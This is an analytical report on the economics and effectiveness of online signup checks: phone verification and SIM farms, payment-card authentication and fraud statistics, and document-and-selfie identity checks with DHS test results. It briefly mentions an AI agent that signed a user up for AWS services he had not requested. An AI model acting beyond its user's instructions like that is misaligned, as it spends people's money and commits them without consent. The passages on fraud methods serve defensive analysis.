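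In January, Google therefore blocked only the internet numbers that people could get free by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited all other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Account prices returned to roughly their level before the free numbers came into use. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used the carrier that had supplied 80% before. Some of the rest used internet-telephony services that Google had not seen earlier.

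Thomas and colleagues say only that the influx of cheap numbers "correlates with" the fall in prices, and they had no comparison group. But the change in where the April accounts came from is direct evidence that sellers had to switch suppliers, and the rise in price is what one would expect if the new suppliers charged more. The restrictions reversed the effect of one cheap source of numbers, but sellers still delivered more than 2,000 accounts.

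### One number, many accounts

Fewer than 30% of the numbers behind the disabled Google accounts appeared only once. Reusing a number spreads its cost, and Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out by how much. Suppose a number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account has other costs *c*, such as a CAPTCHA answer, that the attacker must pay every time. With a separate number for each, *g* accounts cost *g*(*K* + *c*). With sharing, they cost

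*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ is the number of phone numbers needed, rounded up. Take SIM cards at 14 cents, the lowest price in the 2014 study, with five accounts per number and one cent of other costs. A thousand accounts then cost $38 instead of $150.

Across all the published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that a service overestimates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 if it assumes one number per account. Sharing numbers between accounts also helps explain why the cheapest sellers in the 2014 figures charged $85 for 1,000 verified accounts when 1,000 SIM cards cost at least $140. In the Google data, 58% of the abusive accounts were verified with numbers that had verified five or more accounts.

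The obvious remedy is to cap the accounts allowed per phone number. Maleki and colleagues show that a low enough cap removes the attacker's saving from reusing a number without raising the price for a customer who wants one account. But a cap inconveniences families and small businesses that share a phone. Carriers also reassign numbers that subscribers give up, so a new subscriber may get one that has already reached the cap.

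A cap on accounts per number works only within one service, though. Dek notes that a single SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and what they charge for other codes is mostly profit. A service for which few people buy codes may therefore be cheap to attack even if it allows only one account per number, because buyers of codes for other services have already paid for the card.

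### Public numbers that anyone can read

Some websites publish phone numbers and every message those numbers receive. A visitor can enter one on a signup form and read the verification code on the website, usually for free. Reaves and colleagues collected 386,327 messages from eight such sites over 14 months. The sites used 421 numbers in 28 countries, of which 62% were mobile and 35% were internet telephony. A service that blocked all internet telephony numbers would have missed most of the sites' numbers.

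The researchers concluded that people mainly used these sites to evade account-creation rules. Just over half of the messages they classified support this, but the category is broad. About 18% were codes for creating an account, and another 33% were codes for linking an account or app to a phone. The linking codes probably include many new registrations with messaging apps, but also people moving an existing account to another number.

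*Your Code is 0000* (2023) later found far more traffic. It followed 17,141 phone numbers on 29 sites for 12 months and collected over 70 million messages, nearly 80% of which contained a one-time code. Much of the increase is because the study covered more sites, but each phone number also received, on average, more than four times as many messages as in the earlier study. Some of the sites appeared to have close ties to sellers of phone-verified accounts.

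*Your Code is 0000* also found that Google, Facebook, banks and governments were all sending codes to these numbers, and concluded that online services had no effective protection against them. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a service may have sent a code but refused the account at a later step. Still, the numbers are listed on public websites, so a service that wanted to refuse them could start by collecting them there.

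Another defence is to ask for a second code later, when the applicant may have lost access to the number. In the Google study, access to the numbers behind abusive accounts typically lasted less than an hour, compared with a month for genuine ones. Reaves and colleagues doubted that this would work, since half of the public numbers they watched stayed in use for 20 days or more. But in their data, 73.9% of the numbers were gone within 31 days, so a second code after a month would have caught most of them. That could help a social network remove dormant fake accounts, but a cloud provider would usually learn too late, because a fraudulent customer can run up a large bill in a few days.

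### SIM farms and number rental

Buyers who need a private number, or many numbers, use a commercial supply chain. It starts with carriers that sell SIM cards and companies that sell internet numbers. A SIM farm puts the cards into SIM boxes, devices that hold dozens of cards each and pass incoming messages to a computer. A number-rental service then sells the use of a number to receive a single verification code. The buyer chooses a platform and a country, pays, and sees the code on a web page. Some buyers open accounts for their own use, and others open them to resell.

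Researchers at the University of Cambridge describe large account sellers that take bulk orders and offer customer support, and small ones that resell other people's accounts or open new ones by hand. Thomas and colleagues found a simpler arrangement in 2014, in which people with ordinary phones listed their numbers and passed on verification codes for about 20 cents each. Malware that reads the messages on someone else's phone could also supply codes, without the seller having to buy a SIM card.

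A police operation in October 2025, SIMCARTEL, gives an idea of how large a single supplier can become. Police from Austria, Estonia, Finland and Latvia, working with the EU police agency Europol, carried out 26 searches, mainly in Latvia, and arrested seven people. They seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards, according to Europol's announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. They also took hundreds of thousands of other cards and shut down two websites that sold the service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol*.

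According to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*, investigators linked the network to more than 49 million accounts. That would average over 1,200 per active card, a lot even if every card verified accounts on hundreds of platforms. If the network had also used the hundreds of thousands of other cards, the average would be around 200 or less, which fits Dek's description of the business.

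The confirmed harm is small relative to the number of accounts. Investigators tied the network to about 1,700 fraud cases in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia, or about one known case per 15,000 accounts. CyberScoop puts the losses at about $5.3 million in Austria and $490,000 in Latvia. These totals leave out any victims in other countries, and many of the accounts may have been used for nothing worse than inflating follower counts.

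Some customers of rental services have lawful reasons to use them. One seller told The Jerusalem Post that it operated legally and served software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Someone who doesn't want to give a shop their real number, for example, might pay ten cents to avoid it. Such uses plausibly account for part of the trade but are less likely to explain 49 million accounts.

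### What a verification costs today

The Cambridge index collects its prices with a script that queries the sellers' systems. For each combination of platform and country, the script records the price of a verification and how many the seller has available. The index then averages the prices across sellers, giving more weight to those with more stock. A large, cheap stock that nobody is buying therefore pulls the average down, and the index doesn't measure what buyers paid. Even so, Samuel Woolley, who reviewed the paper for *Science*, told The Jerusalem Post that the method for measuring cost was sound.

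Comparing platforms within one country removes the effect of local SIM prices. The Jerusalem Post found that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp, nearly 40 times the $0.08 for X. Worldwide, a verification averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.12 for Amazon, $0.11 each for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.08 for Shopify.

Jon Roozenbeek, the paper's senior author, suggested that messaging apps cost more because they vet new users more strictly, and called X "quite lax" by comparison. WhatsApp says it looks at technical and behavioural signals as well as the phone number. If stricter vetting is the main reason, a service can considerably influence its own price. Demand probably explains some of the difference too, judging by the election figures.

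The Cambridge team looked at eight platforms in the month before each election and found the price increases only on Telegram and WhatsApp, with no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers to other people, so an account meant to pass as local needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers won't notice if an account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number.

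The table shows what 100,000 accounts would cost at several of these prices, leaving out everything except the phone code.

| Price used | One account | 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| US number for X | $0.08 | $8,000 |
| The same, if only 21% of purchases work | $0.38 | $38,000 |
| US number for WhatsApp | $3.00 | $300,000 |
| Average for a Japanese number | $4.93 | $493,000 |

The second row uses the lower success rate from the Cambridge team's test of US Facebook accounts and assumes that sellers don't refund failures. The researchers attributed much of the gap between sellers to whether the numbers were virtual or on physical SIM cards. A cheap code can therefore cost more overall, particularly on platforms that block an internet address after a failed registration.

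An order for 100,000 verifications might also raise the price, especially in a country where sellers have little stock. This is unlikely for American or British numbers, since sellers keep millions of them available.

A single account is cheap to verify at any of these prices. Sellers offer codes for AWS, one of the platforms in the index, and even at the Japanese average, a code would cost about 5% of the $100 credit that some new AWS customers receive. The price matters more for bulk registration. An operation that earns only cents from each account could pay $8,000 to verify 100,000 accounts but would lose money at $493,000.

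### SIM registration and SIM-farm bans

Many countries require identification to buy a SIM card. If this makes cards harder to collect in bulk, verifications should cost more. The high prices in Japan and Australia fit that explanation, and the Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. But SIM cards are also more expensive in those two countries, and comparing countries can't show how much of the price difference comes from the identity rules.

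Russia and Indonesia both require SIM buyers to identify themselves, yet their numbers were among the cheapest in the index, at 10 cents or less. Registration attaches a name to each card, but the name can belong to someone who sold the card or never knew about it. Infosecurity Magazine describes the SIMCARTEL numbers as registered to people from over 80 countries, so registration evidently did little to hinder the network.

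Limiting the number of SIM cards per person addresses this weakness more directly. Kapoor (2026) reports in *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections* that India began enforcing a limit of nine connections per person in August 2026, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the North-East. Carriers had until 30 November to move to real-time checks. Under a limit of nine, a farm with 40,000 Indian cards would need at least 4,445 names. Recruiting or stealing that many identities costs money, but a seller who verifies 200 accounts with each card can spread the expense over eight million accounts. The rule is too new for its effect to appear in price data.

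The United Kingdom has instead made it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The ban is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. The University of Cambridge's announcement dates it to April 2025, a year too early. The government planned for the offence to take effect six months after royal assent, at the end of October. Courts in England and Wales can impose an unlimited fine, while the penalty in Scotland and Northern Ireland is £5,000. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* advises police and the public on the offence, including on legitimate uses of devices that hold several SIM cards.

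If the government kept to that timetable, the ban took effect about five weeks ago, and nobody can yet say whether it has raised prices. Its effect will depend on whether police can find the farms. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the carrier VodafoneThree recently helped the National Crime Agency and police act against several of them. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes the work as a proof of concept in which the company and the agency shared intelligence to locate farms. Carriers can help because they can see where their SIM cards connect to the network.

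Other British rules target mass texting by criminals. Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* reports that the telecoms regulator has told carriers to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send. A SIM farm that only receives verification codes may never reach that limit.

After Russia banned third-party registration, Russian numbers disappeared from the sellers' stock. This is the clearest evidence so far that a law can remove a country's numbers from the open market. The sellers still offered other countries' numbers, however, which partly supports the usual objection that a national ban moves the supply abroad. In August 2026, BFM.ru's *Физлицам закроют доступ к сим-боксам* reported that Russia also planned to deny private individuals access to SIM boxes.

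How much a ban achieves therefore depends on whether buyers need numbers from that particular country. Someone who wants a British-looking WhatsApp account does, and would have to pay more if British numbers became scarce. Someone opening accounts at a service that treats all countries alike can buy whichever numbers are cheapest, and a ban in one country will hardly affect the price. The equipment may not need to be in the country either. If Infosecurity Magazine is right about the origin of SIMCARTEL's numbers, boxes seized mainly in Latvia were receiving codes for numbers from dozens of countries. (CyberScoop applies the figure of 80 countries to the customers instead.)

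If a service accepts only phone numbers from the country where the applicant's payment card was issued, a fraudster with a Japanese card would have to pay Japanese prices for a number. But a fraudster with stolen cards from several countries would use one from a country where numbers are cheap. The rule would also sometimes block migrants and people who work abroad.

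## What does a payment card prove about a new customer?

A payment card links an applicant to a bank that usually knows who they are, but the service learns little of what the bank knows. A card that passes every check shows that the applicant has working card details and, if the bank asks the cardholder to confirm, that the cardholder probably agreed. It doesn't show who will use the account or whether next month's payment will go through.

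### From card number to bank approval

The signup form first checks the card number without contacting the bank. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, and the form repeats the calculation to catch typing mistakes. One random number in ten would pass, so passing shows only that the number could exist. The leading digits identify the issuer and often the type of card, such as credit or prepaid.

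The service then sends the details to the bank through a payment processor. The bank checks the security code, the three or four digits printed on the card, against its own record. Card-network rules forbid merchants to keep this code after a payment, so a thief who copies a shop's customer database should not find it there. A match suggests that the applicant has seen the card or has a full copy of its details, which a criminal could get by tricking the cardholder into entering them on a fake website.

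In some countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, the bank can also compare the house number and postcode with the billing address on file. Some genuine people fail this check, such as those who have just moved, and some banks don't support it. The bank usually doesn't check the name in an ordinary payment, so a card is weaker evidence of a customer's name than it looks.

The next check is a small authorisation, in which the service asks the bank to reserve a sum and then releases it. Stripe's guidance for software businesses, *Free trial abuse*, recommends confirming that a card can be used for payments by charging one dollar and immediately cancelling the charge. A successful authorisation shows that the card was active and had a dollar available. AWS also holds one dollar on its newer signup route, but a customer renting a powerful machine can spend that much in minutes.

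3-D Secure lets a service draw on what the bank knows about the cardholder. The service sends the payment details to the bank, which either approves the payment after assessing the risk or asks the cardholder to confirm it, often in a banking app. European law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means confirming with at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, so an approval for one purchase can't be reused for another.

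An applicant can pass all the earlier steps with information alone. With a 3-D Secure prompt, the bank asks the cardholder to approve or reject the payment, which is useful when an AI agent has filled in the form. The prompt could have alerted someone like Christian Posta, whose agent signed him up for AWS services he had not requested. But the bank may skip the prompt if it judges the payment low-risk.

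### Stolen cards and card testing

Most online card fraud starts with stolen card details, and the victim often still has the card. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, attributes 56% of the value of fraudulent remote card payments in 2024 to theft of card details. Lost or stolen cards account for a larger share of fraud in shops than online.

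Authentication by the bank stops many of these frauds, but a criminal can trick the cardholder into approving a payment. The *Rapport annuel de l’Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement 2025* (2026) from OSMP, France's payment-security observatory, describes callers who pose as bank staff and persuade victims to approve payments by claiming that this will cancel them. The report uses fraud on strongly authenticated card payments, which it puts at €140 million in 2025, as a rough measure of this deception.

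Criminals also use signup forms to test which stolen cards still work. Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* explains that card testers run small transactions to see whether the bank accepts the details. According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, they prefer forms that save a card without charging it, because these checks don't usually appear on the cardholder's statement. At the peak of a wave of attacks between February and August 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day.

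Criminals can test stolen cards elsewhere and discard the ones that don't work before signing up with a cloud provider, so a successful authorisation is less reassuring than it would be if they used untested cards. Card testing also makes a provider's statistics harder to interpret. Someone who submits 10,000 cards may want to sell the working ones rather than open 10,000 cloud accounts, but the provider could count every rejection as a fraudulent signup it stopped.

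### Prepaid cards, virtual cards and customers who won't pay

A prepaid card is loaded with money in advance, and some kinds can be bought without a bank account. The buyer of a prepaid gift card may never have been identified. A virtual card is a number that a bank or payment company creates for an existing customer, often with a spending limit. The issuer may know that customer well but not share what it knows with the merchant.

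Virtual cards also make it harder to tell whether an applicant is new. If one person can generate 20 card numbers, a limit of one account per card would still let them open 20 accounts. A new number may cost its holder nothing, whereas even a cheap phone verification costs a few cents.

Stripe warns that virtual cards are hard to screen because legitimate institutions issue them and the card itself carries no sign of fraud. The company also says that a card's leading digits increasingly show whether it is prepaid or virtual. The type of card doesn't reveal the holder's intentions, however. Companies use virtual cards to control spending on each subscription, and people without a bank account may rely on prepaid ones. A provider that refused both would reject many genuine customers.

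Applicants can also use their own card with no intention of paying. They can let the balance run down, cancel the card, or falsely tell the bank that they did not authorise a charge. Adams (2026) reports in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* that the payment processor Adyen sees payment crime falling overall but shifting towards abuse that is hard to distinguish from ordinary customer behaviour. A 3-D Secure approval makes it harder for a customer to deny having agreed to a charge, but it doesn't ensure that the account has enough money to cover it.

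Stripe gives the example of a card that passes a one-dollar check but is declined for a $29 subscription two weeks later. A card with only five dollars on it would pass that check, although Stripe's guidance presents the small charge as a way to expose underfunded cards before a trial ends. A larger hold would catch more underfunded cards, but it would also tie up genuine applicants' money.

### How much fraud bank authentication prevents

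Fraud is rare among European card payments. The EBA and ECB counted 17.06 million fraudulent transactions among about 111 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or about one in 6,500. Fraudulent payments totaled €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of spending. That share was 0.091% for remote payments, the kind a cloud provider takes, and 0.007% for payments in person.

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones. When the recipient's payment company was outside the EEA, they had three times the rate. The table shows fraud as a share of payment value, using French data from OSMP and Cypriot data from Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

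| Payments | With strong authentication | Without |
|---|---|---|
| France, domestic online, through 3-D Secure, 2025 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| France, domestic online, outside 3-D Secure, 2025 | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Cyprus, all card payments, first half of 2025 | 0.011% | 0.037% |

In the first row, the payments without strong authentication had half as much fraud because European rules let payment companies skip the extra step for payments they judge to be low-risk, and in France they seem to choose well. The lower rate is therefore not evidence against strong authentication. Selection also affects the EEA-wide comparison, where the unauthenticated payments include contactless purchases in shops. Fraud is rare in those purchases, so the twofold difference may understate how much authentication reduces fraud online.

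The EBA and ECB report that card fraud was 17 times higher when the counterpart was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. This widely quoted comparison also needs care, because payments to distant countries are more often made online, where fraud rates are higher. In OSMP's figures for French cards, the fraud rate outside the EEA was about 14 times the domestic rate across all channels (0.376% against 0.026%), but about nine times for remote payments alone (0.622% against 0.072%). Some of the remaining gap probably reflects criminals' choice of target rather than the missing authentication.

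Authentication still appears to prevent a good deal of card fraud, but it protects a cloud provider less fully than a shop, which knows the price when the cardholder approves the payment. A provider that bills after use doesn't know the price at signup, so the customer gives it standing permission to charge the card, and the provider later starts each charge itself. These merchant-initiated payments need no fresh authentication. The EBA and ECB put the fraud rate for such payments at 0.15% in the first half of 2024 and 0.12% in the second, above the 0.091% for remote card payments generally.

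In France, merchant-initiated payments made up 58% of domestic online payments made without 3-D Secure or strong authentication, and 65% of the fraud in that group. If both shares are by value, the fraud rate was about 0.15% for merchant-initiated payments and 0.11% for the rest of the group. Merchant-initiated payments also include subscriptions and reservations, so neither source gives a separate fraud rate for computing bills.

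When a provider accepts a stolen card, others can bear much of the cost. Cardholders bore 38% of reported card fraud losses in the EEA in 2024, about €505 million. Their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others, so a provider's own losses can be a poor measure of the harm from fraud its signup check misses.

### Why a payment fraud rate is not a signup fraud rate

The 0.033% can't be read as the share of cloud signups that are fraudulent, because honest customers make many payments, while a fraudster may make one before the account closes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new customers are fraudulent and each makes one fraudulent payment, while the other 980 pay monthly for a year. Then 2% of signups are fraudulent, but only 0.17% of payments are (20 of 11,780).

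Changes in legitimate spending can also raise or lower the fraud rate. French card fraud by phone and mail order fell by 7% in 2025, but the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322% because total spending through those channels fell by 21%.

The official figures also leave out much of what concerns a cloud provider. They don't count a customer who signs up with their own card and lets the charge fail, because no payment went through. They also don't count someone who opens ten free trials with ten virtual cards and cancels them all. They exclude stolen cards that banks declined, so they can't show what share of fraudulent attempts the checks stopped.

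The closest official evidence on a one-time check at enrolment comes from French mobile payments, whose fraud rate fell by 43% in 2025. OSMP attributes the decline to the systematic use of strong authentication when a customer adds a card to a phone. Other changes may have contributed, but the decline supports the idea that checking the cardholder properly at the start can reduce fraud later.

### Evidence from free trials

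Direct evidence on signups comes mainly from Stripe, which sells a tool for detecting abuse and so has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. In Every's interview transcript *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, Stripe says that about 7% of signups at the AI companies it serves come from people opening multiple accounts. On its product page *Abuse prevention*, it says that one in six registrations at AI companies comes from a bad actor it already knows. The second figure may cover more kinds of misconduct. Even 7% is more than 200 times the European card fraud rate, but the gap is believable because those payment statistics leave out so much.

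According to Stripe, AI startups that offer free trials, let customers sign up without speaking to anyone and give direct access to their models see ten times as much attempted abuse as AI companies selling to large businesses. Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* describes a single user who opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company without making a legitimate payment. Some trials don't require a card, so neither figure measures how often card checks fail.

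The Every transcript also mentions a large AI company where only 4% of free trials turned into paid subscriptions. This low rate is weak evidence of abuse, since many legitimate users try a product and decide not to subscribe.

Stripe reports that 95% of the free trials its tool blocks are fraudulent, but that share depends on how common fraud is. If one signup in six were fraudulent where Stripe measured it, only 66% of the tool's blocks would be correct at a service where 2% were. Stripe also says that fraudulent trials fell by 42% at businesses using the tool. Taken at face value, this means that more than half of the fraudulent trials remained, even though nearly all the blocks were correct.

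### Billing after use and prepayment

A provider that bills after use is lending to its customers. If a new customer uses $2,000 of computing in a month and the card is then declined, the provider has already supplied the service and must try to collect from somebody it may be unable to find. If the provider had required payment first, the declined card would have prevented the machines from starting. The provider's loss may be well below $2,000 if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but it is larger if a paying customer was waiting for them.

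Prepayment by card still leaves some risk. If someone pays for the $2,000 balance with a stolen card, the cardholder can dispute the payment weeks later, after the thief has used the computing. Card-network rules often make the cardholder's bank bear the loss if the payment passed 3-D Secure, but that protection may not cover later charges that the provider initiates.

Many services limit what a new customer can use. Stripe recommends hard caps on trial accounts and pausing an account for review if, for example, a script uses its full allowance of 500 requests in four minutes. Suppose an honest customer eventually earns a provider $200 and a customer who never pays costs it $1,000. The provider breaks even if one new customer in six doesn't pay. If it limits the loss on each new account to $100, it breaks even if two in three don't pay.

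With a low limit, a provider can accept a weak card check. This makes business sense, but it also reduces the provider's commercial reason to find out who its customers are. A criminal who pays promptly and uses the machines to attack someone else causes the provider no credit loss.

Prepayment proves that money arrived, but it is weaker evidence of identity than its security suggests. The money could come from a gift card, a friend or a company set up the week before. A well-funded criminal group could pay $2,000 in advance more easily than many students or small businesses could.

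### Paying a host in cryptocurrency

Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. The customer pays from a wallet, which is software that holds the secret keys needed to spend the money, and anyone can create one without applying to a bank. No bank can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it, so a host that takes payment in advance avoids both declined bills and disputed charges.

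A host that accepts cryptocurrency instead of a card gives up most of the identity evidence a card provides. The payment shows little more than that somebody controlled enough money. The host has no issuing bank to authenticate the customer, no billing address to compare and no country of issue to check against a phone number. It also loses a useful way to link accounts, because a customer can pay from a new wallet address each time at almost no cost.

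Cryptocurrency payments can sometimes be traced, however. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so investigators can follow money from one address to another. If the money passed through an exchange that identifies its customers, as the law requires in many countries, police may be able to obtain a name. Some other cryptocurrencies hide the details of transfers, which makes tracing much harder. Tracing also usually happens after the account has been open for some time and has already caused harm.

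A host that accepts Bitcoin can still require a passport before it activates an account. But if it asks only for an email address and a cryptocurrency transfer, it has no customer identity to check or to give the police if they ask.

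## Can a document and selfie check detect a forged applicant?

A document and selfie check requires applicants to photograph a passport or driving licence and then their own face. No other common signup check tests legal identity directly. In the latest US government tests, the best product accepted fewer than 1% of forged documents, but most of its competitors accepted more than 10%. These checks also often reject genuine people. When nearly 4,000 Americans tried five products on their own phones, even the best rejected about one in ten. Credentials that carry a government's digital signature solve most of the forgery problem, though they can't stop someone from lending their identity.

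### From photograph to decision

The applicant photographs the document, usually both sides, and the software may prompt for another picture if there is blur or glare. It then identifies the type of document and compares the layout, lettering and visible security features with those of a genuine one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards, distinguishes two kinds of forgery in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). Tampering alters a genuine document, for example by replacing the photograph, while a counterfeit is a copy made by someone other than the issuing authority. Some products also test whether the physical original was in front of the camera, since a printout or a picture on a screen could otherwise pass.

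A photograph is a poor way to inspect a document because it loses much of the information that holograms and raised print give an official who can tilt and touch the card. Arun Vemury, who runs biometric and identity testing at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), says in Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) that manufacturers don't necessarily design licences with security features meant for online checks.

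The service can also compare the printed details with official records. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, describes how this works at Login.gov, the federal government's shared login service. One company examines the licence for signs of tampering and checks that the details belong to a single person. Login.gov then sends the licence data to a verification service offered by the association of motor-vehicle administrators, and checks that the applicant owns the phone number they gave. These comparisons can expose an invented licence number, but they are much less useful against a forger who has copied a real person's details.

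Next, the software compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that a model converts each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar the two sets are. If the score is above a chosen cutoff, the system treats the faces as belonging to the same person. Raising the cutoff keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine applicants.

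The liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a person present at that moment. A passive check analyses the selfie or a short video without asking for anything more. An active check asks the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

Some services send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who can approve a genuine applicant with a scratched licence. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that face recognition is often more accurate than people, and that its mistakes tend to be on the hardest cases. A reviewer may therefore be unable to correct those mistakes.

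The steps protect against different frauds, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

| What the fraudulent applicant shows | Document check | Face comparison | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged document with their own photograph | Must catch it | Passes | Passes |
| Someone else's genuine document and their own face | Passes | Must catch it | Passes |
| Someone else's genuine document and a fake of the owner's face | Passes | Probably passes | Must catch it |
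| Nothing fake, because the owner does the check for them | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the first row, the applicant is a live person whose face matches the picture, so even a perfect selfie check would pass them. Only the document check and the comparison with official records can stop them.

### Forged documents

DHS has run two rounds of tests at a facility in Maryland. In the first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, 12 systems examined 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, photographed with several types of smartphone. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that accuracy depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. DHS never published the detailed error rates. Vemury told Nextgov/FCW that they were "quite large" and that publishing them could help criminals.

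The second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, did produce public results. They omitted the vendors' names, but several vendors have since identified themselves. The table combines reports by Biometric Update and Mobile ID World with figures vendors released about their own entries.

| Step | Systems | Best result | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | Accepted 0.88% of fakes, rejected 3.15% of genuine documents | Five accepted more than 10% of fakes |
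| Face comparison | 16 | 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons | Three rejected more than half of genuine pairs |
| Passive liveness | 12 | Accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of genuine people | The other 11 missed the DHS minimum for stopping attacks |
| Active liveness | 6 | Accepted no attacks, rejected about 6% of genuine people | Three missed that minimum |

Document checking was the weakest step in the DHS tests. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems missed the threshold for false acceptance and four missed the one for false rejection. Only one system met both. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, by the company with the best result, gives the threshold as a 10% error rate. The fakes came from a DHS forensic laboratory,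 so they were probably better than many that a signup page receives.

Individual systems failed in very different ways. One rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a fake was over three times as likely to get through as a real licence. If a system accepted applicants at random, its false acceptance and false rejection rates would add up to 100%, because it would accept the same share of fake and genuine documents. This system's rates add up to more than 107%, so it did worse than chance.

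Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half of the systems performed no better than chance. Microblink benefits from that comparison, but the published error rates make the claim believable for at least one rival. It is less clear how widely the results apply. Microblink describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, whereas Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. All the documents were American, but a cloud provider accepts customers with documents from almost every country.

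An average false acceptance rate also hides differences between types of fake. The FIDO Alliance groups fakes made by the same production method into "species". If a system accepts 10% of fakes, each fake might have a one-in-ten chance, or the system might catch every fake made by nine methods and none made by the tenth. In the second case, a forger who finds the tenth method can use it to register accounts in bulk, with a success rate close to 100%. Retries may matter less for documents than for CAPTCHAs, because the same fake is likely to fail for the same reason each time, but a forger can learn from the failures and change the method.

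### The wrong face

Face comparison did much better. In the rally, 1,632 volunteers took selfies on three smartphone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals.

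Such tests mostly pair impostors with other people at random, which makes the task easier than in a real fraud. A criminal with a choice of stolen documents would pick one whose owner looks similar. When DHS paired people with others from the same demographic group, the median system made about 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates. The vendor Shufti reports 50 false matches in 250,000 of these harder comparisons, or one in 5,000.

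A false match rate of eleven times 0.01% is about one in 900, so an impostor who uses their own face with one stolen document has little chance of matching its photo. Someone who could try 1,000 stolen documents would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one match. A service can counter this by checking whether the same face keeps appearing with different names, which also helps it find people who already have accounts.

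The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the matching software separately, on large collections of stored photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the 112th-ranked of more than 350 algorithms wrongly rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, at a setting that allowed one false match per million. Matching a selfie to a small picture on a laminated card is harder. In the first DHS round, 55% of errors arose while the software was extracting the face from the document, before any comparison.

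In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, Vemury suggests that face matching is ahead because the government has tested it and given developers feedback for decades. Document and liveness checks have had much less testing and feedback. If Vemury is right, their error rates could fall quickly from current levels once regular testing starts.

### Photographs, screens and masks

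A presentation attack puts something fake in front of a working camera, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. In the first DHS round, about 660 volunteers used six active and 15 passive liveness systems, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The worst result was an 88% miss rate for attacks using screens and printouts, but the median for those attacks was 2%.

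The active systems were hard for genuine people to use. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, and the worst accepted 41%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. The median passive system did not reject any genuine users.

In the second round, passive systems were still easy to use, but most were not secure. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 met at least the minimum standard for accepting genuine people, but only one, made by Paravision, met the minimum for stopping attacks. Paravision says the next-best passive system missed eight times as many attacks as its own, which would be about 14% of attacks. The one active system that met every threshold took an average of 23 seconds, ten times as long as Paravision's.

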